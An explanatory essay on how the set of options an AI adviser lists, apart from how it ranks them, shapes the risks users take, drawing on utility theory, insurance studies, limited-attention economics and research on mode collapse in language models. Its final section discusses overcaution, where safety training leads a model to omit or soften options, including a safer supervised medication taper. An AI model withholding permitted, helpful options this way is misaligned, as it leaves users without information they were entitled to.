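# How the options an AI lists shape the risks people take

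## Options, risk attitudes and the two stages of a recommendation

People now ask AI systems for help with decisions whose outcomes are uncertain, such as whether to change jobs, where to put savings, or which treatment to try. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Any adviser, human or machine, has to choose which options to mention and then compare them. Research on AI and risk has mostly examined the comparison. But an adviser that never mentions the riskiest or the safest option also changes how much risk the person takes, however careful the comparison is.

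Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, collected 508 dilemmas from people's own lives. One participant was considering a new career that would mean paying for training and starting at the bottom. The change might turn out well, or it might waste time and money that a spouse also depended on. One of two model-written answers favoured pursuing the new career "without hesitation", while the other advised against committing yet and proposed treating the change as "a controlled experiment". Most readers would call the first answer bold and the second cautious.

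A difference like that can arise even between advisers who agree about everything they compare. Suppose one adviser lists three options: staying in the current job, asking to move to another department, and taking an evening course while still employed. After weighing the cost, the time and the chance of finding work afterwards, the adviser recommends the evening course. A second adviser lists staying, the evening course, and resigning to train full-time. This adviser uses the same figures, gives the same weight to a bad outcome, and also ranks the evening course above staying, but ranks full-time training highest and recommends it. Neither adviser has made a mistake in reasoning. The first would also have recommended full-time training if the list had included it.

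The feasible set is all the courses of action open to the person deciding. For the career changer, it probably includes many options that neither answer lists, such as going part-time or waiting a year to save. The option set is the courses of action the AI mentions or considers. The option taken is what the person does, which may differ from what the AI recommended. Option generation is the stage that produces the option set, and ranking is the stage at which the AI scores or compares the listed options and may recommend one.

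This distinction matters when reading the evidence. In one check on their results, Fish and colleagues had a language model write two opposed labels for each dilemma, such as "quit your job" and "keep your job", and assign every answer to the nearer one. This method records which option was recommended. It would score the two invented answers above differently, but the scores wouldn't show that the whole difference came from the lists of options.

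*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) separates the same two stages in shopping advice, with a filtering step between them. Its example is a parent who needs a car with six seats for at most $20,000 and will accept an SUV or a minivan. If the model turns "SUV or minivan" into "SUV only", no minivan reaches the comparison, and asking for a more careful comparison won't bring one back. If the model lists a suitable minivan but then chooses a five-seat car, the error happened after the listing stage and needs to be fixed there.

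A language model usually combines the two stages in a single stretch of text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns general patterns, and then refine it, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Training on human or machine judgments of which answers are better is called preference tuning. Both parts of the training can affect which options the model lists. The model writes its answer piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from those it rates as likely to come next, so the same question can produce a different list of options the next time.

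### Risk attitude

Rao's *Understanding Risk-Aversion through Utility Theory* (2020) begins with a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, for an average of $50. If someone finds the toss as attractive as a certain $40, then $40 is their certainty equivalent and the $10 difference is the risk premium. Risk attitude, in this sense, is how much expected gain someone gives up to avoid uncertainty, or to have it. Someone whose certainty equivalent is $50 is risk-neutral, and someone who turns down a certain $55 to play is risk-seeking.

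A common formula turns the attitude into a single number, λ (lambda):

value = mean − (λ/2) × variance

Variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. Both outcomes of the toss lie $50 from the mean, so the variance is 2,500, and a value of $40 requires λ = 0.008. A larger λ means more risk aversion, zero means risk neutrality, and a negative λ means risk seeking. The size of λ depends on the unit of money, so if the same toss is measured in hundreds of dollars, λ becomes 0.8.

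Rao derives the formula from a utility function U, a curve that converts money into satisfaction and flattens as the amounts grow. Near the mean, the expected utility of the gamble is roughly U(mean) + ½ × U″ × variance, where U″ measures how sharply the curve bends. The utility of the certainty equivalent is roughly U(mean) − U′ × the risk premium, where U′ is the curve's slope. These two utilities are equal by definition, so the risk premium is about ½ × (−U″/U′) × variance, and λ is the ratio −U″/U′. The result is exact when that ratio is the same at every level of wealth and the outcomes follow a normal distribution. Tulane University's *Risk and Risk-Aversion Part 1* (2025) gives the same formula for investments and says that a lognormal utility function models investors' preferences better but is harder to work with.

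A coin toss is far from normally distributed, and the approximation fails for a very cautious person. With λ = 0.05, the toss scores 50 − 62.5, or minus $12.50, which implies that the person would pay to avoid a game in which they cannot lose anything. The exact version, based on an exponential utility function, gives a certainty equivalent of about $13.70. With λ = 0.008, the two methods differ by only about 26 cents. The score is convenient, but it is least reliable when risk aversion is strong or the outcomes are lopsided, as they may well be in a career change.

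In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) put such gambles to language models. They offered each model a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure payment, which they varied from 5 to 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as risk neutrality. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models. But the experimenters supplied both options every time. Such results describe how a model ranks options, and would be the same for a model that never thinks of a risky option unprompted. They also may not carry over to recommendations. Among the 29 models that Fish and colleagues kept for their main analysis, choices between lotteries did not predict how risky a model's advice on real dilemmas was, though answers to a questionnaire about risk-taking did.

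### Risk exposure and mistaken odds

Risk exposure is the spread of possible outcomes, or the chance of a bad one, from the option a person takes. It depends on both their attitude to risk and the options they had. Suppose the person who values the coin toss at $40 can choose between the toss and a sure $45. They take the $45 and face no risk. If nobody mentions the sure payment and the only alternative is to leave with nothing, they play and have an even chance of winning nothing, though their attitude is the same. An observer who sees only what an adviser recommends can therefore mistake a gap in the list for a taste for risk or a fear of it. Even a risk-neutral adviser will look risk-averse if the riskier options never reach the ranking.

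A wrong estimate of the odds can lead to the same valuation as risk aversion. Someone with no aversion to risk who believes that the coin lands heads only 40% of the time will also value the toss at $40. Better information about the coin would correct that person's estimate, whereas the risk-averse person already has the odds right. In the career case, an adviser that underestimates the chance of finding work after retraining will steer people towards staying put, and its advice will look like caution.

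A person may prefer a small certain sum because they want certainty, or because they have little use for a large one. In Rao's derivation these are the same thing, since risk aversion is only the flattening of the utility curve. Mikaelson and colleagues regard them as conceptually distinct, but did not try to separate them in the models they tested. A certainty equivalent measures their combined effect.

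### What psychologists mean by an option

Psychologists, too, studied choice long before they studied where options come from. In a typical experiment, participants pick among buttons, objects or gambles that the experimenter provides. *Broadening the Definition of Decision Making*, a 1993 article, called the question of how options get into the set "largely overlooked". Twenty years later, psychologists still had not agreed on a definition of an option.

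*Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) defines an option as a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action, and option generation as the forming of such representations. The word "candidate" separates options from idle daydreams, which a person isn't thinking of acting on, and from plans, which they have already committed to. It also separates options from possibilities, because an option need not be feasible. Someone who thinks of going to see the *Nachtwacht* at the Rijksmuseum tomorrow, unaware that the museum will be closed, has still generated an option. The option set is therefore not simply a subset of the feasible set. An AI can list a training grant the user does not qualify for and leave out one they do qualify for.

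Options also differ in how general they are. In an example from Kalis and colleagues, a person planning a holiday first considers camping, a cruise or a rented cottage, and only after settling on the cottage considers France or Germany. This makes risk harder to assess, because a general option can include specific ones with very different risks. "Retrain", for example, includes both the evening course and the resignation, which expose a household to very different losses. Two lists with the same number of options may therefore cover different ranges of possible actions.

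The most important point Kalis and colleagues make here is that options have an "evaluative load." The options that occur to people usually already have some value attached, based on how pleasant the action would be in itself and how useful it would be for reaching a goal. People don't consider everything they physically could do, such as standing on their heads or buying seven cans of tomatoes, and they evaluate the options more fully later. Kalis and colleagues do not apply this to risk, but if they are right, a dislike of risk could keep a bold option from coming to mind before any explicit comparison. The two stages can be analyzed separately, but one can affect the other, and a cautious list may or may not reflect a cautious attitude.

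Kalis and colleagues had few experiments to draw on and offered their definitions as conceptual groundwork. Kolodny (2013), in *Option generation in decision-making research*, replied that they had explained what option generation is but not how it happens. He warned that naming a phenomenon can create an illusion of understanding it. Kalis and colleagues had suggested that people high in the personality trait "openness to experience" might see more options, but Kolodny thought this linked one unknown to another. He asked for computational models that specify how an agent represents actions, goals and the world, and how it uses these representations to produce a possible course of action. He proposed a network of objects, actions and places joined by probable associations, along which the agent runs internal simulations. His objection also applies to machines, because saying that a language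 model failed to generate the bold option describes its answer without explaining the cause.

*Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, by Morris, Phillips and colleagues, has since partly answered this question for people. Participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. They chose a dinner within 30 seconds, then listed every dish that had crossed their minds. Of those dishes, 66% scored above the midpoint for how much the person liked them in general, but only 49% did for how well they suited the restrictions. Of the dishes chosen, 85% scored above the midpoint for suitability. Participants tended to think of dishes they generally liked, then choose among them by how well they suited the restrictions.

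Those lists rely on people's memory of their own thoughts, and the researchers could not know which dishes each person had failed to consider. Further experiments removed the second problem by using the twelve months as the complete set of options. Participants first learned to associate each month with a number of points, and then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Months with high points came to mind somewhat more often, although the points no longer mattered. The points had no detectable influence on which of the remembered months people picked. Morris and colleagues consider this a sensible way to save effort, although it will sometimes miss the best choice in unusual circumstances. An earlier review, *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019), similarly concluded that the actions people consider by default are likely and generally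 valuable. On either account, an option that is usually a bad idea but suits one particular person would be easy to miss. None of this work tested language models.

### Why omissions are silent

When an AI compares options, the user can doubt or look up the reasons and figures it gives, but has nothing to check for an option it leaves out. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, contrast AI advice on products with older ways of presenting a choice. A shop has shelves, and a retail site's recommendation system selects from an inventory. A language model without such a catalogue composes its short list as it answers, and the buyer may never consider a brand it leaves out. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) similarly treats inclusion as "the event that matters", because an intermediary assembles the set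 and the buyer receives it as finished text.

"Silently" here does not imply an intention to conceal. Users can sometimes raise the missing option themselves, as the career changer can, who already knows that resigning is possible. An omission does the most harm when the user could not have supplied the option, such as a paid apprenticeship they have never heard of.

Researchers face a similar difficulty because, as Hallak and colleagues point out, a model may also consider options that it never writes down. They can, however, compare the written list with a reference set, an independently compiled list of feasible options. Malthouse and colleagues insist on fixing the list of competing brands independently of the answers under study, because a list drawn from those answers would exclude the brands that models rarely or never name. They also repeat each request many times, because a single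 answer cannot show whether an omission is regular or due to chance. An option's omission rate is the share of runs in which it is missing. Market data supply most of the reference set for cordless drills. No such database exists for someone wondering whether to leave a job, so a researcher must work out what that person could actually do before identifying what the AI left out.

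## How leaving options out can look like caution or boldness

An example shows how much a gap in the list can distort an observer's estimate of a person's risk attitude. Suppose the person has five options, with gains measured in thousands of dollars. The gains are normally distributed, so the mean-variance formula holds exactly. Option A's gain is certain, and each later option has a higher mean and a higher variance. The person's λ is 0.04, so each option's score is its mean minus 0.02 times its variance.

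| Option | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Variance | Score at λ = 0.04 | Best of all five when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | above 0.24 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 25 | 4.5 | 0.08 to 0.24 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 100 | 6 | 0.048 to 0.08 |
| D | 11 | 15 | 225 | 6.5 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| E | 13 | 20 | 400 | 5 | below 0.023 |

When all five options are listed, the person chooses D. The last column is calculated from the values of λ at which neighbouring options tie. C scores 8 − 50λ and D scores 11 − 112.5λ, so they tie when λ = 3/62.5 = 0.048, and anyone more risk-averse than that prefers C to D. B and C tie at 3/37.5 = 0.08, A and B at 3/12.5 = 0.24, and D and E at 2/87.5, or about 0.023.

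If the person sees only A, B and C, they take C, the best of the three. An observer who assumes that all five options were available looks up C in the last column and concludes that λ is between 0.048 and 0.08, which is 1.2 to 2 times its real value. If the person sees only A and E, they take E, because 5 is more than 2, and the same observer concludes that λ is below 0.023, little more than half its real value. The person's attitude to risk is the same in both cases, but the standard deviation of their choice is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. Both omissions also leave the person worse off, since in certainty equivalents C is worth $500 less to them than D, and E is worth $1,500 less than D.

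An observer who knows the list makes neither mistake. Taking C from A, B and C shows only that λ is below 0.08, since a more risk-averse person would have taken B. Taking E over A shows that λ is below 0.055. Both ranges are wide but correct, since they include 0.04.

The person still takes D if the list leaves out A, B or E. If only D is missing, they take C and look cautious, even though E, the boldest option, is still on the list. If C and D are both missing, they take E over B and look bold. So an observer can't judge the effect of a list by checking whether it includes a bold option. The same arithmetic applies to an AI that ranks options with λ = 0.04 and recommends the top one, except that the observer then misjudges the AI's attitude to risk instead of the person's.

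### Why choices alone cannot settle the question

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, a method they call revealed preference. If someone takes D when C was available, they presumably prefer D to C. The inference fails if C never crossed their mind. If they considered only D, they would have taken it whatever their attitude to risk. An observer who knows nothing about which options someone considered therefore cannot tell from their choices whether they were averse to risk or missing an option. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not settle the question. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review, makes the same point about whole populations, where several pairs of preferences and attention rules can produce the same pattern of choices.

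Seeing more of a person's choices may still not reveal what they prefer. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, give the example of someone who picks x from {x, z}, x from {x, y, w} and y from {y, w}. If the person looked at every option, they prefer x to the other three. If they may have looked at only some, the three choices reveal nothing about their preferences, because each time they may have noticed only the option they took. The standard model of limited attention assumes that removing an option the person hasn't noticed doesn't affect what else they notice. An observer therefore learns about preferences only when removing an unchosen option changes the choice, which shows that the person had noticed that option. Consistent choices, which are the clearest evidence of preferences in the ordinary theory, provide no evidence of them in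 this model.

When Freer and Nosratabadi applied the standard model to an existing experiment with ten alternatives, they could recover no preferences for 63% of the participants. They then assumed that everyone considers at least two options before choosing. More than 99% of the participants who fitted the first model also fitted the second, and the average number of comparisons recovered per person rose from about one to nine, out of 45 possible pairs. Nine is about a third of what full attention would have allowed.

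Knowing the minimum number of options a person considered also helps in the five-option example, though a minimum of two is not enough. Suppose the person takes D and the observer knows only the minimum number of the five they considered. If it is two, any λ remains possible, since D is never the worst of the five. If it is three, D must beat at least two others, which requires λ below 0.08. If it is four, λ must be below 0.06. Only if the person considered all five can the observer again narrow λ to the range from 0.023 to 0.048.

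Another approach is to vary how hard it is to consider the options. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) reports an experiment that did this with risky choices. The sets of options people considered changed with the difficulty, but the results were compatible with their preferences staying the same. The five-option example also assumes that preferences stay the same. However, the experiment only failed to reject stable preferences, which is weaker than showing that they are stable, and other research finds that preferences can shift with the options shown.

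### Insurance deductibles

The most developed attempts to separate the two explanations study insurance choices. A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. A low deductible is safer but costs more, so economists have long used the deductibles households choose to estimate their risk aversion, usually assuming that each household considered every option.

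Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, dropped that assumption. They studied 7,736 households that first bought car and home policies from a US company between 2003 and 2007. The company offered car collision deductibles of $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000. In the basic model, each deductible has its own probability of entering a household's option set, independently of the others, and at least one deductible is always in it. The household then takes the option with the highest expected utility, given its own risk aversion. The model also assumes that the probabilities don't depend on the household's risk aversion or the price it faces, and that price differences between households are unrelated to their risk aversion.

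Prices do the work of separating attention from attitude. Take a simplified case with two policies, where every household considers the low-deductible policy but only some consider the high-deductible one. The share of households that buy the high-deductible policy at a given price is

share = φ × F(c)

Here φ is the probability that a household considers the high-deductible policy, c is the level of risk aversion at which a household is indifferent between the two policies at that price, and F(c) is the fraction of households below that level. Researchers can calculate c from the prices and the chance of an accident. Suppose the high-deductible policy becomes so cheap relative to the other that every household would prefer it, so F(c) equals 1. If only 80% buy it, the other 20% did not consider it, and φ is 0.8. At any other price, dividing the share of households that buy it by 0.8 gives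 F(c), and repeating this at enough different prices gives the whole distribution of risk aversion.

The method needs prices that vary widely enough to reach that point, and some limit on how households' attention depends on their attitude to risk. If risk-averse households ignore risky policies in some arbitrary way, the method fails in this simple case because two unknowns must be inferred from one number. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle show that certain restricted forms of dependence can still be handled. In one such version, they estimated that risk-neutral households consider each of the safer deductibles about 15% less often than extremely risk-averse households do. This resembles Kalis and colleagues' suggestion that options come to mind with a value already attached.

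In the basic model, households always considered the $1,000 deductible, considered the $500 one 92% of the time, and considered the three safer ones much less often. Yet if every household had weighed all five, the $250 deductible would have been the best choice for more households than any other. The estimate of average risk aversion was 0.0037 per dollar. When the researchers instead set the probability of considering each deductible to 0.9999, the estimate fell by about a third, to 0.0025. To avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $100, a household with the higher figure would pay $431 and one with the lower figure would pay $300. As with the person who saw only A and E, the safer options were often missing from what these households considered, so an analyst who assumed they had weighed all five would have thought them bolder than they were.

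The number of households that chose a $200 deductible suggests that options really were missing. The company charged as much to lower the deductible from $250 to $200 as to lower it from $200 to $100. Anyone willing to pay that much for $50 of extra cover should be willing to pay it again for $100 more, so for practically every household either $100 or $250 is better than $200. Yet Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, found that 15.2% of the 111,890 households in a larger sample chose $200, against 1.1% who chose $100 and 13.7% who chose $250. No degree of risk aversion explains this if households weigh the full menu by expected utility, but it is easy to explain if some households didn't consider the $100 or $250 option. However, nobody observed which options the households considered, and a household that looked at all five and took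 $200 out of habit would look the same in the data.

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues also made much weaker assumptions about the lists. They supposed only that each household considered at least three of the five deductibles, and allowed any relationship between its list and its attitude to risk. When they added the assumption that the length of a household's list is unrelated to its attitude to risk, they found that the choices of at least 76% of households could be explained only by a shortened list. They estimated risk aversion without that added assumption, so they could only place the average within a range, from 0.00105 to 0.00347. A household in that range would pay between $62 and $307 more than the expected loss to avoid the same 10% chance of losing $1,000. At the low end, a quarter of the households could be practically risk-neutral.

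The width of that range shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed lists. When the same researchers assumed that households draw their lists uniformly at random, the premium was about $116, although that assumption did not fit the data. When they gave each deductible its own probability of appearing, much as in the model with Thirkettle, it was about $213. On the same measure, allowing for limited consideration raises the smaller sample's estimate from $200 to $331. It can also lower estimates. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues were partly responding to earlier studies that assumed full menus and found implausibly high risk aversion, and their own range includes much lower values. An analyst who doesn't know which options people leave out can't tell in advance whether ignoring the omissions makes people look too bold or too timid.

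Later work also relaxes the assumptions about attitudes to risk. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (Barseghyan and Molinari, 2023) allows some households to distort probabilities instead of maximizing expected utility. *Context-Dependent Heterogeneous Preferences* (Cattaneo, Ma and Masatlioglu, 2023) lets the same household treat risk differently in two kinds of insurance.

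### When the chooser is an AI

*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an AI that receives a menu and recommends something. The work is purely theoretical and includes no tests on actual models. The AI has a strict preference ranking, which it applies to its own interpretation of the menu. An interpretation operator, I, turns each menu S into the set I(S) that the AI considers. I(S) can leave out options that are in S. It can also include options that are not in S, as when someone asks for an economics paper and the AI recommends one from a political science journal.

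Their one basic requirement is monotonicity: if every option in menu S is also in menu T, then everything in I(S) is also in I(T). Adding options to a menu therefore never makes the AI stop considering an option it considered before. Suppose the AI recommends staying in the current job when the menu is "stay or resign", and the evening course when the menu is "stay, resign or take an evening course". It considered staying in the first case, so it must also have considered staying in the second. Since it recommended the evening course instead, it must rank the course above staying. Kops and Tsakas prove that some ranking and some monotonic interpretation can account for a set of recommendations exactly when the rankings inferred this way never form a cycle.

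Recommendations that pass that test can still fit more than one ranking. In their example the person prefers x (here, the evening course) to y (staying) and y to z (resigning). The AI's recommendations show that it ranks x above y, but they are consistent with z in first, second or last place. Suppose an AI recommends the evening course from every menu containing it, and staying from every other menu. It might rank resigning last, or it might rank resigning first but never consider it, even when it is the only option on the menu. In the first case the AI is cautious, and in the second it has a gap in its option set. An observer who has seen its recommendation from every possible menu still can't tell which is true. The person might agree with every recommendation even though the AI's ranking differs from their own.

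Kops and Tsakas then strengthen the requirement to double monotonicity, under which I(S) is contained in I(T) if and only if S is contained in T. The AI therefore never perceives one menu as contained in another unless it is. An observer can now recover everything in two steps. First, the AI's recommendation from a single-option menu {x} shows what it takes x to be. Its recommendations from pairs of options then show its ranking.

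Kops and Tsakas prove that an AI satisfying the condition can only relabel options, mistaking one for another in a consistent way, so it always considers exactly as many options as the menu contains. Given the full menu, it leaves nothing out, which makes identification possible again. They also show that if the observer drops monotonicity and knows only that the AI always recommends something from the menu, the observer can learn nothing about the AI's ranking from its recommendations.

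The model also differs from ordinary advice in two ways. The AI's choices are deterministic, unlike those of most language models, and the user supplies the list of options. In open-ended advice, the AI writes the list itself, and an observer has even less information.

### Learning a user's tastes from the system's own lists

When the adviser itself misreads a choice in this way, the length of its next list can determine whether the error is corrected. Suppose a system shows our person A, B and C, records that they took C, and fits λ as though all five options had been available. It estimates λ at 0.064, the middle of the range from 0.048 to 0.08. At that value C scores 4.8, B 4.2, D 3.8, A 2 and E 0.2. If the system next shows its two highest-scoring options, C and B, the person takes C again, which appears to confirm the estimate. If it shows the top three instead, the person takes D,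 and the system has evidence of its mistake.

Designers of systems that recommend films and products know this problem well. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) calls one part of it exposure bias: users see only a small portion of the items, so if they don't click on an item, that doesn't necessarily mean they dislike it. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes two users who both rate dramas highly. A system that learns only from what it recommended can wrongly conclude that they have identical tastes. Recommending a film that only one of them likes would have revealed the difference. Routine testing may also miss the error. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) points out that data collected under one recommendation system favour similar systems in evaluations. These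 works are not about risk, but a list of options for a career change can restrict the evidence in the same way.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examine the error in robots that learn what people value by watching them. In their opening example, a shopper notices only an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger bag concludes that the shopper likes bright packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Such robots commonly use a rule in which better options are more likely choices, but not certain ones:

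P(choice c) = exp(β × value of c) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options in the set

β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The assumed set enters through the sum at the bottom. In the five-option example with β = 1, compare the true λ of 0.04 with the mistaken 0.064. If the system uses the real list of A, B and C, the probability of taking C is 0.81 under the true value and 0.62 under the mistaken one, so the choice counts in favour of the truth. If the system assumes all five options, the probabilities become 0.31 and 0.50, and the same choice counts against it.

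Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds, where a person demonstrates a route to a goal past patches of lava. They sorted the cases by how the robot's assumed set of routes overlapped with the person's real one, and by whether the person had access to the best route. The median loss from acting on the mistaken belief was zero in every class. The average loss was large only in the class where the person lacked the best route but had others that were missing from the robot's set. It was 2.06 there, against 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of the person's routes and more. The worst outcomes occur when the person takes the better of two bad routes and that route is the worst in the robot's set. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long walks, when they actually dislike both.

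Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large set, which makes that case less likely. This advice has limits. The system that misread our person's λ assumed they had seen all five options when they had seen three. An AI adviser doesn't have to guess which options it showed, because it can store each list with the choice made from it. Economists studying insurance records could not do this. The adviser still won't know which options the user thought of unaided. Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot could check its assumed set with the person when a choice looks odd. An adviser may only need to ask whether the user had considered D.

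## Why a language model lists some options and not others

When an AI's list leaves out the option that would have suited the user best, the cause may be how developers trained the model or how the model writes lists. Researchers have demonstrated several such influences on jokes, numbers and survey answers. Few of the experiments involve courses of action, so we mostly have to infer how these influences affect the riskiness of advice.

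### How often an option appears in training text

Language models learn from text, so they are more likely to list an option that people often write about in similar situations. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, had Claude 4 Sonnet list US states with a probability for each and averaged the results over ten attempts. They compared these probabilities with how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The two distributions were close, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12 (identical distributions have a divergence of zero). When asked for a single state, the model mostly named one of a few, such as California and Texas.

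The result is good evidence that frequency in text affects which facts a model mentions, although RedPajama is only a stand-in for Claude's own training text and a correlation does not prove causation. Frequency could plausibly have a similar effect on which career or investment options a model lists, but asking it to name states doesn't test that.

Training text could make a model's list of options either bolder or more cautious, because what people write about differs from what they do. People who resigned, retrained and succeeded are more likely to publish their stories than people who stayed in their jobs, so the text may contain too many bold successes. But official guidance and advice columns probably repeat cautious steps, such as building up savings first. A model is also likely to miss rare options, such as a training grant open only to residents of one region, because they appear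 in few documents. Such a grant covers part of the loss if the new career fails, so leaving it out makes retraining look riskier than it has to be.

### A pull towards the ideal

A model's answers may also lean towards what people consider good. In an early test, described in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and a sample value in each of 36 categories. In 24 of them, the sample was on the same side of the average as the ideal. If each sample were equally likely to fall on either side, 24 or more would match the ideal's side about 3% of the time.

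However, many of the samples in the early table are close to 3 whatever the question, including a sample of 3.7 for calories. A model that answers "about 3" to everything will be on the ideal side of the average whenever the average is above 3 and the ideal is below 3, as with many habits that people think they should cut down. Some of the 24 could therefore reflect a default number.

The final version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), includes an experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a hundred figures for the hours people spend on it, with an average of about 45. Each figure came with a grade. GPT-4's samples averaged 46.7 when more hours earned better grades, 36.5 when fewer hours earned better grades, and 44.95 when figures near the average earned the best grades. The request for a sample was the same every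 time, so a default number cannot explain the difference. A misreading of the data cannot explain it either, because GPT-4's reported average was close to 45 in all three conditions.

Sivaprasad and colleagues then tested 500 existing concepts on 15 models and again found that samples leaned towards the ideal. Their online summary, also called *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), adds that this bias was stronger in larger models and after tuning. The bias may not be universal. *Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling* (2026), an informal rerun on a personal website, found it in only 11 of 25 concepts with GPT-4o mini. This evidence is weak because the rerun used one small model and ten runs per question.

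Researchers have shown the pull toward the ideal for single numbers, at least in some models. It is plausible but unproven that admired courses of action also get into lists more easily, which would resemble the finding by Morris and colleagues that dishes people generally like come to mind first. A pull toward the ideal can raise or lower risk. When Sivaprasad and colleagues put GPT-4 in the role of a doctor, it tended to give recovery times shorter than its own estimate of the average, because a quick recovery is the ideal. A hospital that relied on those figures would discharge some patients too early. In a question about household savings, the same pull might favour a larger emergency fund and so less risk.

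### Preference tuning and familiar answers

Preference tuning can strengthen whatever leaning a model already has. Zhang and colleagues argue that human raters have a "typicality bias", which means that they prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no more useful. They model the reward that an answer earns in training as

reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model)

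The base model is the model before its developers refine it, and its probabilities serve as a measure of how typical a text is. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers earns a higher reward.

To check whether α is positive, they used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to score the more typical answers higher for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one base model and 0.65 with another.

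Tuning normally rewards good answers while penalizing the model for moving too far from the base model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best the training can do is

probability after tuning ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Because γ is greater than 1, it makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely.

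Suppose the career changer has four equally useful options. The base model proposes the evening course 50% of the time, staying 30%, a move to another department 15% and full-time training 5%. With γ = 2, tuning squares these figures and rescales them to about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.7%. If the user asks for one suggestion on ten separate occasions, tuning lowers the chance that full-time training comes up at least once from 40% to about 7%. This is mode collapse, a model's tendency to repeat nearly the same answers when many would be valid. The value γ = 2 is only illustrative, since the HelpSteer estimates do not determine γ for any particular product.

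There is direct evidence of typicality bias in the ratings, but it is less certain that this bias causes most of the collapse, because variety falls before preference tuning begins. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly documented model. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and to 10.8% after preference tuning. More than two-thirds of the loss therefore happened before any preference data was used, though preference tuning roughly halved the variety that remained. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* also found less variety in models tuned to human or machine preferences than in base models or models that had only learned to follow instructions.

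Tuning favors whichever suggestion the base model makes most often, whether it is cautious or bold. In the example, that suggestion is the evening course, so tuning hides the bold option. If the base model most often suggested resigning and retraining full-time, tuning would hide the cautious options for the same reason.

### Verbalized sampling

If tuning has made some answers rare without removing them, a different request may bring them back. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model to write several answers with a probability for each. In their ready-made prompt, they ask for five responses, each with a numeric probability, and tell the model to sample at random from the full distribution. In another version, they tell it to sample from the tails, so that each response has a probability below 0.10.

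A tuned model is thought to give the most typical reply to any request. Asked for a joke about coffee, it would tell a very familiar one, but asked for a distribution of jokes, it would give a distribution, which may resemble what the base model learned. In creative writing, asking for a distribution produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly. After preference tuning, Tulu 3 kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety when asked for a distribution, and less than a quarter when asked directly.

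Much of the gain may come from asking for several answers at once. When people rated how much pairs of jokes differed on a scale from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes 2.93, and verbalized sampling 3.01. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, in the same order. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many correct answers and found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse.

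Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the method changes how risky the listed options are. The version that samples from the tails should produce unusual options, but an unusual option may be very safe, like the regional training grant. Users could also easily misread the number beside each option, which is meant to be the probability of that response, and take "0.08" for an 8% chance that the plan will succeed.

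### Safety training

Developers also train models to refuse some requests and to answer others with care. This training could lead a model to leave an option off a list or soften it, for example by turning "resign" into "resign once you have six months' savings". The softened option is often better, but the user may not learn that the original was possible.

Both effects are plausible, but the experiments on variety described here do not separate the effects of safety training from those of the rest of a model's tuning. A direct test would be to give one model the same dilemmas before and after its safety training and compare the lists.

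If safety training removes mainly dangerous options, it lowers the risk of those that remain, but there are likely exceptions. Suppose someone has decided to stop taking a medicine that is dangerous to stop abruptly. An AI that won't discuss stopping will also leave out reducing the dose gradually under a doctor's supervision, which is safer than stopping abruptly if the person is going to stop anyway.

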